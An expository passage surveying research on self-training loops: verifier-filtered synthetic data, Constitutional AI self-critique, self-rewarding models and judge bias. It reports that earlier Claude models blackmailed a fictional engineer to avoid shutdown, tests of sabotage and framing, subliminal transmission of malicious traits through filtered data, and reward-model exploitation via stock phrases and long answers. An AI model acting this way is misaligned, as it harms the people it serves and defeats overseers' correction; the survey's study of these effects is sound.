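Yi and colleagues drop the assumption of a reliable filter and study a loop whose answers are numbers. In their linear regression model, an outcome y is a weighted sum of the inputs x plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The aim is to learn the true weights, θ*. The first estimate comes from real data, and every later round has three steps:

1. The current model generates outcomes by adding noise to its own predictions.
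2. The verifier accepts a pair (x, y) if |y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc.
3. The model fits new weights to the accepted pairs alone.

Here θc is the verifier's estimate of the weights, r is the margin of error around it, ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and σc allows for noise. The verifier outputs only yes or no. Yi and colleagues assume that the true weights lie within r of θc, but not necessarily at θc itself.

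The analysis also uses perpendicular input vectors, which splits the problem into separate estimates of single numbers. For example, one such number might have a true value of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier estimates this number as 0.12 and accepts values between −0.88 and 1.12.

The model's estimate moves away from 0 even if it starts exactly there. The generated values are symmetric around 0, but the filter rejects more low values than high ones, so the average of the accepted values is 0.085. With unlimited samples, the next two rounds give 0.110 and 0.117. The estimate approaches 0.12, where the filter rejects equally on both sides.

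The filter causes this convergence by making the update map a contraction, so each update brings any two estimates closer together. Without a filter, the average of the generated values is the current estimate m, so the map is m′ = m. This map has slope 1 and every estimate is a fixed point, so any error in the estimate remains.

With the filter, the slope of the map equals the variance of the accepted values divided by the variance of the generated ones. The filter cuts off both tails, which reduces the variance, so the slope is below 1. In this example it is never above 0.29, so each round leaves at most 29% of the distance to the verifier's estimate. This holds for any starting point, so the basin of attraction is the whole number line.

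The loop therefore tracks the truth only as well as the verifier's estimate does. If the true value were 0.2 and the verifier stayed the same, the loop would still end at 0.12.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, found evidence that unfiltered retraining of a language model is also neutral on average. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions in each of five rounds, and measured its output entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain of the next token. When they used exact random samples and trained on each answer once, entropy barely changed from the first round to the last (0.292 to 0.296). When they dropped the least probable tokens and trained on each answer twice, it fell from 0.293 to 0.117. The neutral result comes from a single run, but it supports the view that the sharpening in many loops comes from details of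 sampling and training.

A stricter filter speeds up convergence but does not change the endpoint. If the verifier in the example accepted values within 3 of its estimate instead of within 1, each round would remove less than 3% of the remaining distance, and halving that distance would take about 26 rounds.

The estimate converges exactly only if the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit. If the number stays the same, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the verifier's. Yi and colleagues also show that a filter must reject values that are too low as well as values that are too high. If it rejects only the high ones, the average of the accepted values is always below the current estimate, and over time the estimate falls without bound. A verifier that penalizes answers only for being too long could likewise push a model toward ever shorter ones.

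### Better at first, worse later

A biased filter can still be useful for one round because it reduces random error. If the first estimate averages n₀ real measurements and the second averages n₁ accepted synthetic ones, its expected squared error, in units of σ², is approximately

m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀ + m₂/n₁.

Here m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the mean, the variance and the third central moment of the noise that passes the filter when the model is exactly right. The first term is the bias the verifier introduces. The second is what remains of the original sampling error, and the third is new sampling error, which disappears if synthetic data are plentiful.

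With 100 real measurements, the first estimate in the example has an expected squared error of 0.0100. After one round of filtering, the bias contributes 0.085², or 0.0072, but the original sampling error has fallen to about 0.0008. The total is now about 0.0081, lower than before, so someone who tested only this round would conclude that the filter works. After the second round, however, the error is 0.0121, worse than at the start, and with further rounds it approaches 0.12², or 0.0144.

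If the verifier's estimate is exactly right, the bias is zero and every round helps. However, about 8% of the original squared error remains after one round, even with unlimited synthetic data.

### Experiments with numbers, images and summaries

Yi and colleagues ran simulations that agreed with the theory. They estimated eight weights from 100 real data points, then ran one round with 800 synthetic points, which improved the estimate when the verifier's bias was small and worsened it when the bias was large. In a 60-round experiment with a biased verifier, the estimate converged to the verifier's weights rather than the true ones, and it converged faster with stricter filters.

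For a more realistic test, Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. A classifier served as the verifier, estimating how likely each image was to be real. In each of 40 rounds, the generator trained on the top-scoring tenth of its images of each digit. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. The best filtered generator reached an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images deteriorated badly.

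The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 real images, though, so the generator was learning indirectly from those images through the verifier's choices, not from 500 images alone. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the gains were smaller, and in some runs they stopped early or reversed.

The third experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, to summarize news articles. Yi and colleagues first trained it on an eighth of a standard dataset. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarized the training articles, and the researchers retrained it on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Test scores rose for several rounds and then leveled off, while retraining on unfiltered summaries brought no clear gain.

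Yi and colleagues take this plateau as support for their theory, but the support is weak. The filter used the human-written summaries directly, so it had no bias by the test's measure, and the theory predicts continued improvement in that case. The limits of a very small model and the way it wrote summaries are more likely causes. It always chose the most probable next word, so the filter received only one summary per article.

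### Which verifiers are good enough?

Even a poor verifier meets Feng and colleagues' threshold for a single round of training if the generator is reasonably good. When half of the labels are wrong, the verifier only has to accept correct labels more often than wrong ones.

A more capable model isn't always a better verifier, because acceptance rates depend on the particular generator's mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that filtering Llama 2's news summaries with the stronger Llama 3 gave worse results than filtering them with Llama 2 itself.

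Stricter checking isn't always better, even when the verifier checks against the right answer. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a regression loop in which the verifier accepts an answer only if it is within a fixed tolerance of the true value. A lower tolerance makes the accepted answers more accurate, but it leaves fewer of them and can change which questions they cover.

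For example, a model might estimate short distances well but overestimate every long one by about 10 kilometers, with a random variation of 1 kilometer. If the tolerance is 5 kilometers, nearly all the short-distance answers pass and almost no long-distance ones do. The next model learns nothing about the questions that most needed correction. More random variation would let some accurate long-distance answers through, which is one reason Sheen and Zhou find that a moderate amount of noise can give better results than very little.

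When training updates all the parameters and the tolerance is well below the noise, the inherited part of the squared error is roughly proportional to the fourth power of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance divides that part by about 16. When training updates only some of the parameters, as developers often do to save computation, tightening the tolerance can first reduce the total error and then increase it.

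Filters can also reduce variety. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), selecting data by quality scores such as the model's confidence often speeds up the loss of variety. Yi and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their image experiment, where the verifier disproportionately rejected types of images that were hard for the generator to produce.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that a filter relocates collapse rather than eliminating it, because the model ends up imitating the verifier instead of itself. It describes this as an improvement, since developers can measure a verifier's error on a separate set of adversarial cases. This argument is reasonable if those cases resemble the answers the loop will eventually produce. In the three-answer example, the verifier judges 78.5% of the answers correctly at the start but only 29% in round 50.

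### Confidence as the verifier

The verifier that takes the fewest resources is the model's own confidence. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering by confidence can prevent collapse even if the loop receives no real data or outside judgments. It also proves that with neither this filter nor enough real data, errors grow exponentially over the rounds.

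The proof concerns one kind of self-verification. As Sumit and colleagues describe it, the model generates several candidate answers to each prompt, and the original base model, which never changes, scores them. The standard for accepting answers is therefore fixed, as in Yi and colleagues' loop.

A calculation shows why a fixed standard helps. Suppose the base model gives the truth a probability of 60%, one error 30% and a second error 10%. After some unlucky rounds, the current model gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. If the filter accepts each answer with a probability equal to the base model's confidence in it, the truth's probability rises to 49% after one round and 66% after two. If the filter uses the current model's confidence instead, the truth's probability falls to 20% and then 6%.

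The theorem's error bounds guarantee stability by ruling out runaway deterioration, but they do not guarantee that the answers are true. The base model's confidence depends only on what that model has already learned. If the 60% answer were a common misconception, the filter would restore it after every disturbance. If the facts changed while the base model stayed the same, the filter would accept the same answers as before, so the loop itself would do nothing to track the change.

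A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to which candidate is best, as it was when Feng and colleagues' model ranked its own eigenvalue predictions. Self-checking is more useful on tasks like the Countdown puzzles, where a model can verify an answer more easily than find one.

Sumit and colleagues tested a simpler confidence filter, which kept the more confident half of the model's answers in each round. They rescaled the starting model's confidence to match its accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions, then applied the same rescaling after five rounds. Average confidence was then 4.6 percentage points higher than accuracy. When they kept a random half of the answers instead, it was 0.3 points lower. Accuracy was about 56% in both cases.

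This result comes from one run of the confidence filter, and it doesn't contradict Fu and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a different filter and a different kind of failure. But the filtered model was about as accurate and more confident when it was wrong, so measuring accuracy alone can miss a drawback of self-verification.

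## Self-critique under a written constitution

A verifier can also apply a written standard. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 to make chatbots less harmful, a language model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, then trains on the results. People write the principles, but the model interprets them and judges whether an answer satisfies them, so the loop can correct only the faults that the model detects.

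### From critique to preference

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with a model that had learned from human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The first stage has four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt that invites a harmful response, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbor's wifi.
2. It receives one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and criticizes its answer accordingly. In the wifi example, it notes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal.
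3. It rewrites the answer to remove the fault. Steps 2 and 3 happen four times per prompt, with a new draw each time.
4. The original pretrained model trains on all the revisions, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a pretrained language model, receives both answers and a principle, and outputs the probability that each answer is better. These probabilities train a preference model, which learns to score single answers. The preference model also learns from 135,296 human comparisons of which answer is more helpful. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to earn high scores.

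The 2022 version went through these stages only once. The method becomes a full self-training loop when the resulting model generates and evaluates the data for its successor.

### What the first experiments found

In open-ended conversations, crowdworkers judged the constitutional models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels of harm. The constitutional models also almost never gave evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". Part of this advantage may come from a change in instructions. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

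The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still usually less harmful than the original answers. Large models did about as well when they rewrote the answer without critiquing it first. Each further revision raised the harmlessness score and lowered the helpfulness score.

With too much reinforcement learning, the models became harsh toward users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. The preference model evidently scored such phrases highly, although no principle called for them.

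Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with the much smaller Llama 3-8B. The share of attacks that got a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%, but the average score for conversation quality also fell, from 6.1 to 5.5 out of 10. The final model sometimes kept repeating its closing pleasantries. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions, which the model had imitated. The critiques looked for harm, so the emojis were not flagged and passed into the training data.

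Zhang concludes that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models. Results from one small model are weak evidence for that, and cleaner revisions might have prevented the problem. The experiment also wasn't a closed loop, because OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between the answers in the second stage.

### How Anthropic uses its constitution in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude, the company's model, uses this constitution to write conversations, produce answers that comply with it, and rank possible answers. Later versions of Claude can train on this material, so the loop now runs across generations of models.

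*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such dataset. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests where the alternative was being shut down. To reduce such behavior, the researchers had Claude write and then answer questions from users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule. Claude then reviewed each conversation against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

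After training on the rewritten answers, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 1% of tests that offered opportunities for blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. When the training data was made without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, only slightly below the 22% before this kind of training. The result is good evidence that a model can use a text to produce better training data than it writes by default. But the tests measured conduct in a few invented scenarios, not the accuracy of factual claims.

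In the same work, Kutasov and colleagues tried to select good examples with their existing preference model. This worked worse than a filter that only removed examples of misbehavior, and even that filter lowered the rate only to 15%. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognizing appropriate behavior in these situations.

### An answer that the critic accepts

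Critique and revision reach a fixed point when the critic finds no fault in the answer under any principle in the constitution. As with convergence to a verifier's estimate, the endpoint depends on the verifier, which here is the model's reading of the constitution.

The process may never reach such an answer. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a person asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks, and the second critique calls that response "perfect". The third critique is that the answer, now slightly reworded, should condemn theft more strongly, and the fourth is that the discussion of illegality may be too intense for young children. Some critique requests encourage this because they ask for the strongest argument that the answer was harmful instead of asking whether it was.

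The process uses a good deal of input from outside the model. In the 2022 version, people wrote the principles, the sample critiques and 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and judged which answers were more helpful. The model supplied its interpretation of the principles, its beliefs about the world and its evaluation of each answer.

The text does influence where training ends. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discuss a specification of how the model should behave. Two models that then received the same fine-tuning could adopt different values if their specifications differed.

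But the text leaves much undecided. Researchers at Anthropic wrote more than 300,000 queries that force a choice between values and gave them to models from four companies. They found thousands of cases where a specification contradicted itself or allowed more than one interpretation. In such cases the model's response depends on its own interpretation. The constitution also isn't entirely an outside signal, since *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors.

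Human preference data come from outside the self-training loop but don't always favor the truth. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze what happens when people prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. If the learned reward is one point higher for agreement, moderate training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, which raises its probability to 54%. Training twice as strong raises it to 76%. The effect disappears if the model already gives the correct answer such high probability that it almost never agrees.

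### When author and critic share a false belief

Police in the United States and Britain don't require people to wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing, and waiting can be dangerous. Suppose a model has absorbed the common belief that the wait is required, and its constitution tells it to be honest and to prevent harm.

Suppose the model first gives the correct advice, to call at once, in 30% of its answers. When it reviews an answer that recommends waiting, it objects only 10% of the time. When it reviews the correct advice, it objects 40% of the time, perhaps because it thinks the advice is misinformation that would waste police time. Each objection leads it to switch to the other answer. After one revision, the share of correct answers is

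0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25.

With more revisions, the share of correct answers approaches 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, whatever its starting value. In general, if the critic objects to wrong answers at rate c and to correct ones at rate d, the share settles at c/(c + d).

The second stage makes the false answer more likely. If the feedback model prefers the false answer in 80% of comparisons, its odds are 4 to 1, and a standard preference model learns to score that answer higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β then multiplies the odds by e^(1.39/β), as in majority-vote training. With β = 0.5 the factor is 16, so the false answer goes from 80% to 98.5%.

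The critic applied the constitution faithfully throughout. The principle of preventing harm even strengthened the error, because the model treated the correct advice as the harmful one. If the police did have a 24-hour rule but the starting model and its text were the same, training would end at the same answer, so the loop doesn't track the truth here. A sentence in the constitution about missing persons could fix this case, but no constitution can list every fact.

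The same arithmetic shows why self-critique can work well against slips. Suppose the model can answer another question correctly but slips 30% of the time. If it flags 80% of those wrong answers and only 5% of correct ones, accuracy rises from 70% to 90.5% after one revision and settles at 94% with further revisions.

### Models that reward themselves

Self-rewarding models drop the separate preference model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of how to grade answers. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each from 0 to 5. They then trained it to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest-graded one. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those from GPT-4 Turbo.

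| | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement of its grades with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

The most encouraging result is that the model became a slightly better judge without more human examples of grading. A small blind comparison by the researchers also favored the later models. But factual accuracy slipped and answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get higher grades. The model was instructed to award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but not to check whether each claim is true.

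Later rounds have often gone badly. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) trained two smaller models in *CREAM*, grading each answer by how much more probable it had become since the start of training. Llama-2's average accuracy on five tests fell from 49.4% to 48.0% after one round and to 40.1% after two. With an outside reward model grading the answers, accuracy rose to 59.4%. The comparison favors the outside model, though, because that model also used the correct answers to the training questions.

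Self-rewarding made little difference to Llama-3's accuracy, which went from 80.2% to 81.0% and then 80.7%. Successive versions of the model also ranked the quality of answers differently. After the first round, the new version's rankings were slightly negatively correlated (−0.22) with its predecessor's.

Wang and colleagues weakened training when the two versions ranked the answers differently. After two rounds, accuracy reached 83.4% for Llama-3 and 50.5% for Llama-2. The model's rankings were still right at most 70% of the time, but training less on unstable judgments seems to prevent some of the damage.

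*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) likewise reports that win rates dropped in the third round for both of the self-judging methods it tested. Reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed to the drop. Gains can also slow with outside feedback. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a fixed "gold-standard" reward model supplied the preferences, and improvement began to level off after three rounds. The difference from self-judging is that the learned rewards moved closer to the gold standard over the rounds.

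*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that a judge trained on its own confident labels can improve if its initial accuracy is above 50%. The paper's experiments are consistent with this, but they also show that repeated training on similar data stops helping and may do harm.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. However, the paper's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it, and its "optimal" answer is the model's own most likely one. An ideal update with this reward raises every probability to the same power above 1 and rescales, just as a low sampling temperature does. If the power is 2, three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% move to 66%, 24% and 11% in one round, and then to 87%,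 11% and 2%. The theorem therefore guarantees that the model's initial lack of confidence in its most likely answer fades, even if that answer is false.

### Do models prefer their own text?

A model might also grade answers highly because they are its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. To separate favoritism from quality, the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer, and found that a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did. All eight models showed this bias, with or without a list of grading criteria. Telling them which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias.

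The same pattern could arise if the model relies on the same beliefs when it writes an answer and when it critiques one. If those beliefs favor a certain drug as the right treatment, the model will recommend it and later approve the answer that recommends it. The comparison can't distinguish this effect from a bias toward the model's own style, but either would weaken self-critique.

Other studies dispute how common self-preference is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that judges often make mistakes on hard questions whoever wrote the answers. A fair test would therefore measure whether a judge favors its own wrong answer more than an equally wrong one from a similar model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for quality, although the judges varied a lot. Where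 the bias does exist, replacing the judge with a related model may not remove it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges favor models from their own family and models that behave like them.

When a model judges only its own answers, a preference for its own text over other models' text can't directly distort the loop, but a preference for some of its answers over others can. Some of the work that *Who Judges Matters* reviews links self-preference to low perplexity, meaning that judges favor text they find predictable. Such a judge would favor the model's most typical answers, so the loop would cause sharpening even if the judge were instructed to select for something else.

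*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how bias changes when models repeatedly criticize and rewrite an answer. It compared each model's score for its own output with an independent measure of quality, on tasks that included translation and mathematical reasoning. Over successive rounds, the models' scores for their own answers rose more than the quality of those answers did. This bias was smaller in larger models and when models received accurate outside feedback.

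### Correcting answers without outside feedback

Self-critique can produce better training data only if models can improve their answers unaided. Early tests on reasoning were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review their answers and fix any problems. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On questions about everyday situations, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

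The researchers also explained that some earlier studies had reported success because they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never reconsidered a correct answer. Without the key, asking a model to find problems can lead it to invent them, much as the critic did in the grocery store example. *Are You Sure?* (2023) similarly found that models did worse after someone challenged their answers.

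Training can fix much of a model's difficulty in correcting itself. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a Gemini model to make a second attempt at each problem. Before training, the second attempt at competition mathematics was 11.2 percentage points less accurate than the first, and afterward it was 4.4 points more accurate. The model corrected itself without help when tested, but it had learned to do so from rewards based on an answer key. Many later reasoning models check their own steps as they work, and their developers also trained them on problems with checkable answers.

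In results from 2026, self-correction works best when the model can compare its answer with something definite. In the Countdown experiment by He and colleagues, a model judged its own answers to arithmetic puzzles by comparing them with the target number. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, the model used a section of the constitution for comparison. Neither task requires the model to discover a fact about the world.

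### Traits that pass through filtered data

Even a critic that catches every visible fault may not stop a model from passing on its traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers, then trained a student, another copy of the same base model, on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

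More serious traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but the student trained on the rest still gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions. Students of normal teachers almost never did.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that slight statistical patterns carry the trait, not any hidden meaning in the numbers, and that only a model with similar parameters picks them up. A short calculation shows why such patterns are enough to transmit it.

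Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small amount δ. Its output on any input then differs from the starting model's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce its squared error against the teacher's output, its parameters change by about ηJᵀJδ. The component of this change in the direction of δ is proportional to the squared length of Jδ, which can't be negative. So the step moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the input has nothing to do with owls.

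Constitutional training often meets the condition of a shared base model, since the model that writes the revisions and the model that trains on them can start from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues did not test constitutional training, so the extent to which it passes on traits this way is unknown. If an unwanted trait spreads through such data, a stricter critic won't help, because the text contains nothing objectionable, but using a different base model to write the data might. The mechanism can also pass on good traits, so it doesn't inherently favor falsehood.

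### Truth and conformity to values

Anthropic designed the 2022 method and its principles to reduce harm. None of the 16 critique requests is about whether the answer is true, and only two of the 16 principles for comparing answers mention honesty. One revision request is for a less controversial answer, which could count against a claim that is true but unpopular.

A single answer can also mix facts and values. When someone asked how to "get rid of" homeless people, one of the constitutional models replied that forcing them into shelters is "both unethical and illegal". A critic checking for respect might approve the whole sentence, but whether forcing people into shelters is illegal depends on where and how it is done.

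A factual claim can be wrong because of facts independent of the constitution. Philosophers disagree about whether the same holds for values. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so a model could follow a mistaken constitution perfectly and still be wrong. Many anti-realists deny that there are such truths. On their view, a loop can at most conform to the values in the text, or to those of the people it is meant to serve.

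Researchers can measure conformity without settling this dispute. If changing the constitution changes the model's behavior to match, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, the training is making the model follow the text. Developers may want this for values, but it would be a defect for facts, because changing a document about how a chatbot should behave doesn't change when the police will take a report.

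### The case for self-critique

Defenders of self-critique can reply that judging an answer may be easier than writing one (the generation-verification gap), because a critic can check a finished answer against one principle at a time, while a writer has to attend to everything at once. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that large models that reasoned step by step were becoming competitive with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

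The principles can also require honesty explicitly, as Anthropic's 2026 constitution does. This should help most when a model can recognize faults in its own answers. For example, it may recognize on review that it flattered a user or invented a citation, and training on the corrected answers can make such faults rarer. A critic can also require the model to admit when it is unsure, which prevents some false claims even when the model can't supply the right answer.

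Honesty in this sense means that a model's statements match its beliefs. If the model in the missing-person example only weakly believed the 24-hour rule, an honest answer would express doubt and suggest calling the police to ask. If it were certain of the rule, it would still be honest in advising the person to wait.

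## Whether a closed loop can gain knowledge

A model that is certain of a false rule can't find the mistake by consulting its own beliefs. A general argument extends this to every closed loop, meaning one that receives no outside signal, and concludes that no such loop can gain knowledge:

1. Each new model depends only on the previous model and on random choices, such as which answers it happens to sample.
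2. The random choices have nothing to do with the facts, so later models depend on the world only through the first model.
3. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, later models carry no more information about the world than the first one did.
4. Therefore the loop can't gain knowledge.

The first three steps are sound for a loop that really is closed. The fourth doesn't follow, because a model can contain information it doesn't yet use.

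### The inequality and the unseen coin

The mutual information I(W; M) is the number of bits by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about W. Let W be a fact, M₀ the first model and M₁ the next. We can split the information that the two models jointly carry about W in two ways:

I(W; M₀) + I(W; M₁ | M₀) = I(W; M₁) + I(W; M₀ | M₁),

where the bar means "given". The second term on the left is zero, because someone who already has M₀ learns nothing more about W from M₁. The last term can't be negative. So I(W; M₁) ≤ I(W; M₀), and the same reasoning applies to every later round.

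Suppose someone flips a fair coin after the first model's training ends. The first model has no information about the result, so later models have none either. The loop may make the model 99% confident of heads, but if it outputs "heads" with probability q regardless of how the coin landed, it is right with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2.

Winning lottery numbers are close to a real case, because people write little about them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked leading models about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models came to both recognize and state the right prices and scores for recent years, but did not fully do so for lottery numbers in any year.

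In practice, few loops are perfectly closed. A model can learn that a bridge collapsed from the question "In what year did the bridge collapse?", and a developer who keeps the version with the best test score uses the answer key to choose the model.

### More accuracy from the same information

Now suppose the first model's training data included one report of the coin flip, from a witness who is right 80% of the time. The model repeats the reported result with probability 0.8 and otherwise gives the opposite one, so it is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If a loop makes it always repeat the report, its accuracy rises to 80%. The model had the report all along, so its information about the coin stays at 0.28 bits. No other way of using the report could raise its accuracy above 80%.

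Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) build a theory of sharpening on this idea in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Their simplest proposal is that a language model's "hidden knowledge" could be stored in the probabilities it assigns to whole responses. A model can easily compute the probability of a response it is shown, but finding the most probable response can be intractable.

For example, a model might start a response with A 60% of the time and then choose evenly among four endings, so each full response has a probability of 15%. It starts with B the other 40% of the time and then continues the same way 90% of the time, which gives that response a probability of 36%. Choosing the most probable token at each step leads to A and misses the most probable response. Huang and colleagues prove that this method always finds the most probable response if that response has a probability above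 one half.

Their basic training method samples N responses to each question, keeps the one to which the original model gives the highest probability, and trains on it. This only works if the most probable response turns up in the sample. If its probability is 1%, 50 samples include it about 39% of the time and 300 samples about 95%. The theory summarizes this in a coverage coefficient, the average over questions of

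1 / (probability of the most probable response).

If that probability is 50% on half of the questions and 1% on the other half, the coefficient is (2 + 100)/2 = 51. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that learns only by sampling responses and computing their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Their method comes close to that minimum. A reinforcement-learning version that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on coverage, but only for model families with a suitable structure.

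In experiments with 50 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school mathematics, compared with step-by-step choice using the original model. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because the researchers picked combinations of model and task that looked promising and reported the best version from each training run.

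The theorems guarantee convergence to the model's most probable response, which may not be correct. In the tests, correct responses tended to be more probable than incorrect ones. But selecting for probability sometimes lowered accuracy, in some cases because it favored short responses that left out the reasoning.

### When judging is easier than answering

A model can also have hidden knowledge in its ability to judge answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's answers after the model has filtered them, minus their accuracy before. In the one-question model, this is

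p′ − p = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (ap + b(1 − p)).

With p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the gap is 0.23. It is positive only if the model accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and it is zero when p is 0 or 1. Song and colleagues point out that each round of training improves the model by at least the gap minus the loss from the training step. The loop is therefore guaranteed to improve only while its filtered data are better than the model's unfiltered output by more than that loss.

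They measured the gap for models from the Qwen-2 family on trivia questions and on small Sudoku puzzles (all figures are percentages or percentage points):

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: accuracy | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| Trivia: gap | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku: accuracy | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Sudoku: gap | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

Checking a Sudoku is far easier than solving one, but only the largest model could take advantage of the difference. On trivia, checking offered almost no advantage at any model size. Song and colleagues suggest that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, so judging answers adds little.

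Davidson and colleagues qualify that explanation. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them as they learned. The models could consistently recognize the right answer before they could produce it, but the gap usually closed with more training. So the gap does exist for facts, but mainly for half-learned ones, and a broad trivia test may contain few of those.

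In the same experiments, when the researchers changed an invented fact and continued training, the models switched to the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. A loop that uses such judgments to filter its own facts can't remove the outdated answer.

### How the gap closes

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Single answers became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct fell, probably because the models rejected rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

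Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the process with two equations. Let S be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers and V its uncertainty about the answers it selects as best. Both fall at a rate that depends on the difference between them. In the simplest version,

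dS/dt = −αk(S − V) and dV/dt = −βk(S − V),

with α larger than β. The difference then shrinks exponentially. If S starts at 1.0, V at 0.6, and α is twice β, S falls by 0.8 and V by 0.4, and both settle at 0.2. A larger initial difference would take the model further.

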